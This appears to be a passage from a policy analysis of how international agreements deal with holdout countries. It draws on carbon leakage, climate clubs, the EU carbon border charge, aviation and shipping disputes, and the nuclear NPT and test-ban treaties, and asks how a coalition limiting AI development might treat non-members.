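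Trade data may also miss the companies that respond by building their next factory elsewhere. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of carbon markets. Forecasts from economic models put leakage at 27% on average, ranging from −8% to 90%. Studies of actual outcomes found no statistically significant effect on international trade, but found that companies shifted investment. In China's regional trial markets, the shift happened within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 per tonne. For AI, the location of new data centres might therefore be an earlier sign of leakage than the number of customers who switch to a foreign model.

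In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, each additional 10% of world emissions that the coalition covers lowers the estimated leakage rate by nearly five percentage points. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness is 28% if the European Union acts without China and 3% if China joins.

Leakage can occur even if no company moves. When a coalition burns less coal and oil, world prices fall and outsiders burn more. A cap on AI computing could have a similar effect if members bought fewer chips and manufacturers sold the surplus to a holdout at a lower price. To prevent this, the coalition would have to combine the cap with export controls.

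### Paris after two US exits

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 ended Kyoto's division between countries with emissions limits and countries without them. Every party must submit a target, but each chooses its own and faces no penalty for missing it. To take effect, the agreement again needed 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but this time the share was of global emissions. Governments met that threshold in less than a year, and the agreement took effect on 4 November 2016 with the United States, China and the European Union as parties.

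President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Parties could not give notice during the agreement's first three years and then had to wait another year, so the exit took effect on 4 November 2020. The United States rejoined under President Joe Biden on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. In January 2026 he also ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention to which the Paris Agreement belongs.

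No other government had left the Paris Agreement by the time of the second US exit. Nicaragua and Syria joined after the United States announced its first withdrawal in 2017. Argentina called its negotiators home from the 2024 climate conference but stayed in the agreement. The record on targets is more mixed. New Zealand weakened its methane target in October 2025, and most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges. But in September 2025 China promised its first absolute cut in emissions, of 7% to 10% from their peak by 2035.

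The norm that every country should have a climate target has survived two departures by the United States, the world's second-largest emitter. This norm is easy to keep, because a government that wants to do less can lower its target without leaving. Real emissions cuts are still costly, and in *Better understanding the cross-border spillover effects of climate change mitigation*, Dellink (2026) reports continuing concern that leakage will undermine stricter policies under the new pledges.

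### Whether voters wait for other countries

Free-riding is the usual explanation for weak climate agreements. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) blames it for Kyoto's failure. In his simplest model, each country counts only the damage its emissions do to itself, so ten equal countries acting separately would each set a carbon price at a tenth of the efficient level. With economies as unequal as the real ones, the average price would be about 12% of that level. He concludes that only penalties on outsiders can sustain a large coalition that makes deep cuts.

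If voters reasoned like this, learning that other countries were not cutting emissions should make them less willing to pay for cuts at home. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz tested this idea in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), which covers the United States and 25 other countries. They found little support for using less fossil fuel only if others did the same. People were much more willing to punish polluters by other means, such as economic sanctions or public criticism, especially when the polluter was breaking a treaty.

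Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer ran experiments in the United States and India and found that support for acting alone on climate change was fairly robust. In 2019 Liam Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer concluded from experiments in the United States and China that other countries' failure to keep their Paris commitments was unlikely to undermine public support for the agreement.

Other evidence suggests that voters still care how many countries participate. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements, and they preferred those with more participating countries. The findings are compatible, since someone can prefer a wide agreement and still support a national policy without one.

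Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger go further in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), arguing that governments adopt climate policies whether or not others do, and that the main conflict is inside each country, between those who would gain from the policy and those who would lose. A coal company has reason to oppose a carbon tax even if every other country has one. They also point out that much of the evidence for free-riding fits their explanation equally well. In the Senate's 1997 vote, for example, senators may have feared that China would free-ride, or they may have used China as an argument to protect industries at home.

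The surveys weaken the claim that voters force governments to wait for holdouts. Free-riding may still matter, though, because governments also listen to industries that face foreign competition. It is also uncertain whether the findings apply to AI, since voters who accept higher energy prices so that their country can cut emissions alone may oppose limiting AI alone for fear that a rival will gain a military advantage.

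## Climate clubs and carbon border charges

Nordhaus proposes a *climate club*, a group of countries that adopt a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on everything they import from countries that don't. Members could reach the minimum price with a carbon tax or a permit market. The tariff would be the same percentage on all goods, regardless of the carbon emitted in making them, because its purpose is to make countries join by penalising those that stay out.

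Nordhaus expects a charge on the carbon in each product to put little pressure on governments, though it may sound fairer. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a charge at other countries' borders would hardly affect emissions from its coal-fired power stations.

### Fifteen regions and a tariff

Nordhaus tested the club in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. He tried carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, each with tariffs from zero to 10%. A region joins if membership makes it better off, counting only its own climate damage, its cost of cutting emissions and the effect of tariffs on its trade.

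Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the target carbon prices. At targets of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in all 15 regions. At $50, a 5% tariff secured over 90% of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10% tariff could not bring everyone in. With medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 one, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. A club with few members also buys too little from outsiders for its tariff to hurt them much. Coal-heavy economies were the most reluctant to join. South Africa joined in 45% of the cases with a tariff and India in 53%, compared with 83% for the European Union.

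Nordhaus works through the US decision at a carbon price of $25, with the other rich countries already in. Without a tariff, joining would leave the United States $1.2 billion a year worse off than if no country cut emissions, while staying out would leave it $7.0 billion better off because others make the cuts. With a 4% tariff, staying out would leave it $8.6 billion worse off and joining would leave it $35.5 billion better off. Much of that gain comes from the tariffs it would impose on countries still outside, so the gain would shrink as they joined. The United States would still have a reason to stay, because even at a 2% tariff, being the only country outside would cost it $10 billion a year in trade, more than the $8.2 billion it would save by leaving.

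The model leaves out retaliation. Nordhaus wants governments to amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid outsiders from retaliating, and he assumes that outsiders obey. He also rules out payments between members because he fears endless renegotiation. For example, if three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them more than 110 to switch sides. The ozone treaty's fund avoided this problem, but it had far less money to divide than a climate fund would.

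### How large a penalty must be

In the ten-country game with *b* = 0.3, each member of a full coalition gets 2.0, and a country that leaves while the other nine carry on gets 2.7. A penalty of at least 0.7 on an outsider therefore makes full membership stable. The minimum penalty is 1 − *b*, the cost of restraint minus the benefit a country gets from its own restraint, so it falls to 0.4 when *b* = 0.6. A larger benefit thus makes a full coalition easier to hold together when there are penalties, although it led to a smaller stable coalition without them. Nordhaus finds the reverse because he raises the carbon price in step with the damage, and deep cuts cost far more than shallow ones.

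The calculation assumes that nine countries are there to impose the penalty. Suppose instead that each member can impose a penalty of 0.1 on each outsider, so the total penalty an outsider faces depends on how many countries have joined.

| Members already in | Outsider's payoff if it stays out | Its payoff if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
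| 8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

A coalition of ten is now stable, but so is a coalition of four, because a fifth country would still rather stay out and accept the penalty. The last two countries gain from joining only after eight have joined. Penalties of this kind can keep a large coalition together, but a small one needs some other way to grow.

Retaliation would make the threat even weaker. When the tenth country joins, each of the other nine gains 0.3. If each would lose more than that from the holdout's retaliation, they do better to drop the penalty, unless they expect the holdout to give in soon.

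### Later models

A climate club's results depend heavily on who founds it. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, modelled 18 industries in 13 countries, the European Union and five groups of neighbouring countries. They first tested border taxes without a club, added to the carbon taxes that governments would choose out of self-interest. Even the best-designed border taxes achieved only 3.4% of what a globally optimal carbon price could. Many emissions come from goods that never cross a border, and border taxes don't prevent leakage through cheaper fuel. The taxes in the model also depend on the average emissions of a foreign industry, so a single factory can't lower its tax by becoming cleaner.

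In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, members achieved ten to twenty times as much when they used the threat of trade taxes to make governments join. A club founded by the European Union alone reached 33% of the best possible cut in emissions. With the United States as co-founder, every country joined at a carbon price of up to $53, and world emissions fell by 18.6%. Adding China as a founder raised that maximum to $89 and the cut to 28%, which is 68% of the best possible. The model includes retaliation by outsiders with their own trade taxes, but the founders' commitment is taken as given.

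Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, found that the club that would do the most for the world's welfare does not include every country. It has a carbon tax of $110 per ton and puts a 50% tariff on outsiders' goods. It leaves out Russia and some other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. These countries sell oil and gas and trade relatively little else, so they would lose more from the carbon tax than from any such tariff, which can at most wipe out their gains from trade. A tariff on their oil and gas exports would hurt them much more, and in Bourany's model it gets every country to join.

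He also explains why an ordinary carbon charge at the border is a weak threat. Producing an average dollar's worth of goods emits about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so at $110 per ton the charge is roughly three cents. To match the 50% tariff, members would have to charge $1,250 per ton.

Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, proposes a club that asks less of outsiders. The United States and the European Union form the first tier and set a high carbon price for themselves. Every other country must charge at least 43% of that price or face tariffs. This gives the founders a reason to raise their own price, since doing so also raises everyone else's. World emissions cuts reach 32% of the efficient level, compared with 7% when each country acts alone and 9% when the same two founders form an ordinary club that nobody else joins. The tiers resemble the differentiated limits that Gilligan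 recommends for treaties, except that the second tier has not agreed to its share. Iverson expects critics to call this "neocolonial bullying", and replies that climate policy cannot overcome free-riding unless somebody uses coercion.

Iverson chose 43% as the highest demand that would not start a trade war, a figure that depends on his assumption about how much outsiders will tolerate. In Bourany's main results, outsiders don't react. When he lets them retaliate together, members have more reason to leave a club with a high carbon price and moderate tariffs, though a large enough club can threaten to escalate and still win. Outsiders in these models retaliate only with tariffs, but real governments can also use other measures, such as sanctions on officials, and can direct them at one member at a time.

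### The European Union's border charge

No group of countries has tried Nordhaus's design. Unger, in *Climate club politics*, reviewed 136 publications and found no existing climate club that imposes tariffs or a carbon charge on outsiders. Most existing clubs exchange knowledge and advice. Joining can also require very little. Most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance had no coal power, or had nearly phased it out, when they joined.

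The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is the nearest thing to a club penalty. This law covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report the emissions from producing these goods since October 2023, and have also had to pay for those emissions since 1 January 2026. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) explains that the charge is meant to replace the free permits that European producers received as protection against competitors with lower carbon costs.

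An importer must hand in certificates for the emissions from making the goods. The certificate price follows the EU's carbon market, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues CBAM operational rules and proposes downstream extension*. If a foreign mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide to make a tonne of steel, and European permits cost €80, the importer owes €160, less a reduction while European mills still get some permits free. If the mill has paid €15 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer deducts €30. If the mill's government gave it two-thirds of its permits free, the deduction is only €10.

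This deduction gives governments some of the incentive that a club would, because a government that prices carbon can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that a foreign carbon price counts only if it is compulsory and applies to goods sold at home as well as to exports. A government therefore can't collect the money by taxing only exports to Europe.

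Companies may still find ways to avoid the charge. A steelmaker could send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting its total emissions. A manufacturer could import car parts made abroad from steel on which no carbon charge was paid. To close the second gap, the EU's governments and parliament reached a provisional deal on 1 December 2026 to extend the charge to 417 manufactured products from 2028 (The News International, *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee*, 2026). The deal includes an emergency brake for price spikes and still needs formal adoption (Silva, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, 2026).

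### Has the charge spread carbon pricing?

According to the European Commission, about 80 carbon-pricing schemes covered some 28% of world emissions in 2025. In November 2026 the Commission published rules that recognise schemes in Turkey, China, India, South Korea, Britain and several other countries. The list is poor evidence of the influence of the EU's carbon border charge, because South Korea opened its carbon market in 2015 and Britain set up its own when it left the EU's.

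Turkey is the clearest case. Its trade ministry published a plan in 2021 for adapting to the EU's climate policy, including the border charge, and its parliament passed a law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market. The EU is Turkey's largest export market, so without a carbon market at home, Turkish exporters would pay heavily into the European budget.

China opened its national carbon market in July 2021, the month the Commission proposed the charge, but it had run regional trials since 2013. The national market covered only power stations until 2025, when China added steel, cement and aluminium, all of which the EU charge covers. The choice of industries suggests European influence, although Chinese officials had talked of adding them for years.

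India created the legal basis for its scheme in 2022 and set it up in 2023, while protesting against the charge. Companies earn credits by beating an emissions target. In *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices* (July 2026), Shukla and Shandilya doubted that the EU would treat the scheme as a carbon price. The November rules allow for such schemes, as long as companies are under a binding obligation. Britain, which plans its own border charge from 2027, has also recognised the Indian scheme, but Open Magazine's *UK CBAM Explained* (2026) points out that exporters must still prove what they paid.

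All of these governments had adopted a scheme by late 2026, not just announced one, but a scheme with generous free permits may collect very little. Importers start buying European certificates in February 2027 to cover their 2026 imports, so any effect so far has come from governments preparing for the charge. A better test will be whether countries that sell a lot of steel and cement to Europe raise their carbon prices faster than similar countries that don't.

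The charge has also provoked opposition. India and South Africa have repeatedly attacked it as a unilateral measure, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), and the dispute took up much of the November 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) warned that the conflict could escalate. The United States got further by bargaining. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the European Commission promised to seek more flexibility in how it applies the charge. India has moved towards the norm in practice by adopting a carbon market, while rejecting the EU's right to demand one.

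### When outsiders hit back: aviation

The EU had met much stronger resistance in 2012, when it brought airlines into its carbon market. Airlines needed permits for the whole route of every flight to or from a European airport, so an airline flying from Beijing to Frankfurt needed permits for its emissions over Siberia. The EU gave away most of the permits, and the charge would probably have added only a few euros to a long-haul ticket. Other governments objected mainly to Europe's claim to regulate emissions outside its airspace.

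American airlines sued, but the EU's highest court ruled against them in December 2011. China then forbade its airlines to pay without official permission, and Airbus complained that China was holding back orders for its aircraft. India told its airlines not to comply. More than twenty countries, including Russia and the United States, met in Moscow in February 2012 and drew up a list of possible countermeasures. In November 2012 President Barack Obama signed a law that allowed his transport secretary to bar American airlines from taking part.

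The European Commission had backed down two weeks earlier, proposing to suspend the charge for flights to and from other continents. It said it wanted to give the UN's aviation agency time to agree on a global measure. Later laws extended the exemption until the end of 2026, while flights within Europe still needed permits.

The agency did agree on a global scheme in 2016, under which airlines pay for emissions cuts elsewhere to offset the growth in their own emissions. Participation was voluntary for countries until 2027. The European charge may have hastened this agreement, but the result was much weaker than the rule it replaced. Fewer than thirty European countries had tried to charge the rest of the world's airlines, and China and the United States could each seriously harm a European industry.

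### When outsiders hit back: shipping

A shipowner can register a vessel under another country's flag within days. If a carbon charge applied only to ships registered in willing countries, many owners would therefore register elsewhere, which is one reason the charge's supporters wanted a worldwide rule. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft of such a rule, the Net-Zero Framework, by 63 votes to 16. It would require ships to meet falling limits on emissions from their fuel or pay for the excess. Part of the money would help developing countries move to cleaner ships.

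The United States had walked out of those talks and warned of "reciprocal measures", as Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) recounts. Shortly before the October vote on final adoption, the United States threatened visa restrictions, commercial penalties and sanctions on officials, and threatened to close American ports to ships registered in countries that voted in favour, according to TerraDaily. Governments then voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision by a year.

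The two votes are not strictly comparable, since it is easier to support a delay than to reject a rule outright. But the main oil exporters were already opposed in April, so they can't account for most of the swing. The threats were well aimed because they fell on individual governments, many of which had little to gain from the framework and a lot to lose if their ships or diplomats could not enter the United States.

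Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reports that the framework survived another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact. But when the IMO's members met in London in the first week of December, they never held the session that was to adopt it. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most members, including the EU, China and Brazil, still supported the framework, but the meeting approved a weaker outline as the basis for new talks in April 2027. The outline leaves the size of the cuts open and includes an option, based on a proposal from Saudi Arabia, Iraq and others, that would let shipowners who miss their targets invest in green projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into a fund.

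The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the issue could make it harder to agree on the detailed rules afterwards (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). The new rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would start complying in 2030. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country might go to the International Court of Justice (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026).

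The IMO's 2023 goal of net-zero shipping by about 2050 still stands, but the expectation that polluting ships should pay is weaker than it was in April 2025. Supporters of a charge have a fallback, because since 2024 the EU has charged ships that call at its ports for their emissions. For a voyage that starts or ends outside the EU, it counts only half the emissions, a smaller share than it tried to charge airlines for in 2012.

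### An equivalent for AI

An AI club could copy Nordhaus's proposal and put a tariff on all goods from a country that refused the agreed limits. A charge on AI products alone would be harder to design. The EU can charge for a tonne of carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. Regulators have no such unit for the danger of an AI model, and the computing power used to train it would be a crude substitute. Models are also harder than goods to stop at a border.

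Members would probably find it easier to exclude holdouts than to tax them. They could bar their companies and public agencies from buying models whose developers had rejected the limits, or stop selling chips to the holdout, as several draft AI treaties propose. Exclusion would matter to a developer that needs foreign customers. A government that wanted AI for military advantage might accept the loss, much as oil producers in Bourany's model accept a 50% tariff. His climate club can leave those producers out and still achieve most of its aim, because they produce only part of total emissions. An AI club would find it harder to leave out a country with a leading developer.

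Penalties against AI holdouts would also hurt the members that impose them. In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, which makes the threat believable. He contrasts this with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would raise energy prices in Europe. A ban on a holdout's AI models would resemble the energy sanctions, because members' companies would lose useful tools. A ban on selling chips to the holdout would mean lost sales for members' chipmakers.

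The holdout could then retaliate. If the United States stayed out, a European and Asian club would be penalising the country whose companies design most of the leading AI chips and many of the most capable models. Washington could withhold both, and the shipping dispute suggests that it would pressure members one by one. China has less control over advanced chips, but it refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, which electronics manufacturers need. It restricted exports of several of them in 2025 during a trade dispute with the United States. It could also stop publishing the files of its models, though members would keep any they had already downloaded.

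Whether members should accept such retaliation depends on how much they gain from the holdout's restraint. In the ten-country game, the last country to join adds only 0.3 to each member's payoff. In the three-developer example, the yearly risk of disaster would fall from 11.8% to 3.0% if C matched the precautions of A and B. A and B's governments could reasonably endure a trade war for a gain of that size, but not for a slightly higher carbon price.

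## Two nuclear treaties: one started without holdouts, one waited for them

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, needed 43 ratifications and took effect in March 1970 without France, China, India, Israel or Pakistan. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), adopted in 1996, needs ratification by 44 states it lists by name. Nine of those ratifications are missing, so it is still not in force.

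The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise to negotiate on disarmament and not to help other countries get the bomb. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, it can expect help with civilian nuclear technology.

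The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could enter into force once forty states had ratified it along with the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the three governments that keep its official records. So France, China and countries that were working on a bomb could not block it by refusing to join. Membership grew from 97 states at the end of 1975 to 141 at the end of 1990, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020). By 1995, India, Israel and Pakistan were the only countries with nuclear capabilities that had made no binding promise.

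Countries that stayed out lost little at first because the treaty, unlike the ozone agreement, did not ban trade with them. According to a 1992 French Senate report, by 1975 more than half of the nuclear power plants the United States had exported had gone to countries outside the treaty.

### Why France and China joined

France had rejected the treaty as an infringement of its independence, but had followed its terms voluntarily since at least 1976, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991). In June 1991 President François Mitterrand announced that France would join. With the Cold War ending, France had less reason to stand apart from both superpowers, and Mitterrand wanted more influence over disarmament. Claire Tréan wrote in Le Monde that the decision would "put no new constraint on France".

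It also left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. An American envoy pressed Beijing to join that same month, and in August Premier Li Peng told Japan's visiting prime minister that China would do so. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* describes the visit as the first by the leader of a major industrial democracy since the 1989 massacre of protesters in Beijing. Joining a treaty that Japan and the United States cared about helped China repair its foreign relations. China acceded on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August, according to the US State Department's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992).

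The treaty's cut-off date allowed both countries to join without giving up any weapons. India, a third holdout, first tested a nuclear device in 1974, after that date, so it would have had to disarm and join as a non-nuclear state.

### Three countries that gave up and three that did not

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in July 1991. The French Senate report attributes the decision to the end of the conflicts in Namibia and Angola and to calmer politics at home. Argentina and Brazil had run rival nuclear programmes since the 1970s. After both returned to civilian rule, they jointly renounced nuclear weapons in November 1990 and agreed on verification checks. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

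In all three countries, the motive for having a bomb had faded before the government joined. The treaty was still useful to them because inspections let them prove they had stopped.

India, Pakistan and Israel still had reasons to stay out of the treaty. India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear bomb two years later. Indian governments also objected on principle to a treaty that lets five countries keep weapons it denies to everyone else. Pakistan said for years that it would join if India did. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but has long wanted a last resort against hostile neighbours.

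Outside pressure on the three was uneven. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1990 because President George H. W. Bush could not certify that it had no nuclear weapons. Israel's programme was more advanced, but Congress had written the aid laws so that they would not apply to it, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Nonproliferation Treaty Crucial in Post-Cold-War World* pointed out. Pakistan could reasonably conclude that the penalty depended as much on its usefulness to Washington as on its nuclear programme.

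### Does membership reduce weapons programmes?

In the early 1960s, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 20 countries would soon have nuclear weapons. Nine have them today. Supporters of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty take this as evidence that it works. They add that no country has managed to build a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections, a point made in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from CSIS, an American think tank.

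But other factors also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the French Senate report, the slump in the nuclear industry after 1975 may have contributed more than the treaty, since cheap oil, high costs and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl left few reactor sales to control. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* cites the difficulty of making bomb fuel and American alliances, which protected countries such as West Germany that had no bomb of their own.

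Comparing members with non-members isn't enough to show whether the treaty reduced proliferation, because governments choose whether to join. A country that never wanted a bomb has little reason not to join, and it then counts as a success for the treaty even though the treaty changed nothing. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* summarises 13 statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

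Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used measurable features of each country to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty in a given year. Then they compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. For example, if two countries each had an estimated 60% chance of being members in 1980 and only one was, the other's behavior shows roughly what the member might have done outside the treaty.

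They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance per year of pursuing nuclear weapons, against 1.14% for a member. If those rates stayed constant, about half of non-members would start a programme within ten years, compared with about 11% of members.

The method works only if the measured features capture how much each government wanted a bomb, and governments that want one have reason to hide it. Two countries may have the same measured features while one is secretly planning a weapon and stays out of the treaty for that reason. Few countries have tried to build a bomb, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so recoding a handful of cases can change the result. CSIS concludes that the question may be impossible to answer with statistics, but still regards the study as the most credible attempt. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that the hidden differences would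 have to be quite large to reverse their finding.

The treaty seems to have reduced the number of weapons programmes, though by less than the sixfold difference suggests. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) finds that members are more likely to comply when few others have cheated. Violations may therefore do more damage when an agreement is new than when it is well established.

### The suppliers' group and its exemption for India

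India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven countries that exported nuclear technology began meeting in London to agree on common rules, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's 1977 guidelines listed sensitive goods that members would sell only if the buyer promised not to use them for explosives and let the IAEA inspect them. France was a founding member and agreed to restrict its exports alongside its competitors, even though it would not join the NPT until 1992.

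The guidelines had gaps. In 1976 France agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The French Senate report found that the contract did not break the guidelines, even though Pakistan's stated purpose was hard to reconcile with peaceful use. France later dropped the deal under American pressure. The guidelines also did not cover the training of foreign engineers, who could take home skills useful for a weapons programme. Many developing countries saw the group as a cartel of rich countries that added to the discrimination already in the treaty.

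Tighter controls also pushed buyers towards illegal suppliers, which the report called inevitable. The worst case came to light a decade later. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all NPT members at the time. This is the closest the treaty has come to leakage, because restrictions among members helped create a market for a supplier in a holdout country.

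In 1992 the suppliers adopted a stricter rule. They would sell reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear state only if it opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection. The NPT defines India as a non-nuclear state, so the rule applied to it. In September 2008, after heavy lobbying by the United States, the group exempted India. The group decides by consensus, and several members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, resisted until the last days.

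Critics of the exemption say it rewarded a holdout. India could now buy foreign reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons, a privilege that countries such as South Africa had obtained only by disarming. Importing uranium for power stations also let India use more of its own scarce uranium for bombs. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. China then agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that they were covered by an agreement made before China joined the group in 2004. Since 2009 Pakistan has blocked talks on a treaty to end production of bomb material, citing the advantage India gained.

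Supporters reply that India was never going to disarm, and that the exemption got it to accept rules it had previously rejected. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, align its export controls with the group's guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It has kept these commitments. But India had exported little nuclear technology before 2008, so the new export rules changed less in India than they would have in Pakistan.

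No country left the NPT because of the exemption, and the collapse that some critics feared did not happen. The exemption did most of its harm in South Asia, where it gave Pakistan and China grounds to demand exceptions of their own. The suppliers might have limited that harm by setting conditions that any holdout could meet, instead of making an exception for one country. They also have less leverage over India now, because it already has most of the trade that full membership of the group would bring. India has sought membership since 2016, but China opposes it because India has not joined the NPT.

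### North Korea leaves, Iran stays

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992. Inspectors soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it, and agreed in 1994 to freeze its programme in return for fuel and reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

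In 1992, before any member had left, the French Senate report warned that a member could acquire the technology, then withdraw on three months' notice and risk little more than disapproval. North Korea did later face severe UN sanctions, but kept its weapons.

Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty nevertheless did its job. They say that because neither the treaty nor the IAEA can punish anyone, both should be judged by whether they expose violations in time for others to act. Inspectors caught North Korea violating the treaty, and their evidence led to the 1994 deal. By the same standard, the treaty failed badly in Iraq, a member that hid a large weapons programme until it lost the 1991 Gulf War. According to the French Senate report, inspectors then found that Iraq had been 12 to 18 months from a bomb.

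Iran has been a member of the NPT since 1970 and says its programme is peaceful. The IAEA's board has twice found that Iran broke its inspection agreement, in 2005 and in June 2025. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities later that month. Iranian lawmakers threatened to leave the treaty, but Iran still took part as a member in the treaty's review conference in New York in April and May 2026.

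The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that countries were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy six months later.

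Every member's obligations stay in place when a conference fails, so the failures are weaker evidence of decline than they may appear. The attacks on Iran are more serious for the treaty. Israel, a nuclear-armed holdout, and the United States, one of the treaty's founders, bombed a member that had been under inspection. North Korea, which left the treaty and built weapons, has not been attacked. Other governments may conclude that leaving is safer than staying. So far none has acted on that conclusion, and the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons remains much stronger than the expectation that the five recognised powers will give theirs up.

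The treaty's members also still disagree about its original holdouts. The 2015 conference failed when the United States blocked a proposal for a meeting on ridding the Middle East of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Arab countries wanted the meeting mainly because of Israel, one of those holdouts.

### The test ban and its 44 names

Diplomats negotiated the test ban in Geneva, where every decision required consensus. China, Russia and Britain did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. To bring those three in, the negotiators agreed that the treaty would take effect only after 44 named countries ratified it, all of which had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. This gave India another reason to stay out, because it objected strongly to being named, and it blocked the text in August 1996. Supporters then took the text to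 the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts.

India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed the test ban treaty. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified it. The US Senate voted it down in 1999. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests or keep the American arsenal reliable without testing. Egypt links its ratification to Israel's joining the NPT, so Israel's absence from the NPT helps to block the test ban. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Putin said this mirrored the US position, and that Russia would not test unless the Americans did.

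About 180 countries have ratified the test ban. Tonga became the latest in 2026, and every country in the Pacific region has now ratified, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*. Under the NPT's rule, which required ratification by three depositaries and forty other countries, the test ban would still not be in force, because the United States, one of those depositaries, has not ratified it. If any forty ratifications had been enough, it would have taken effect by the end of 1999.

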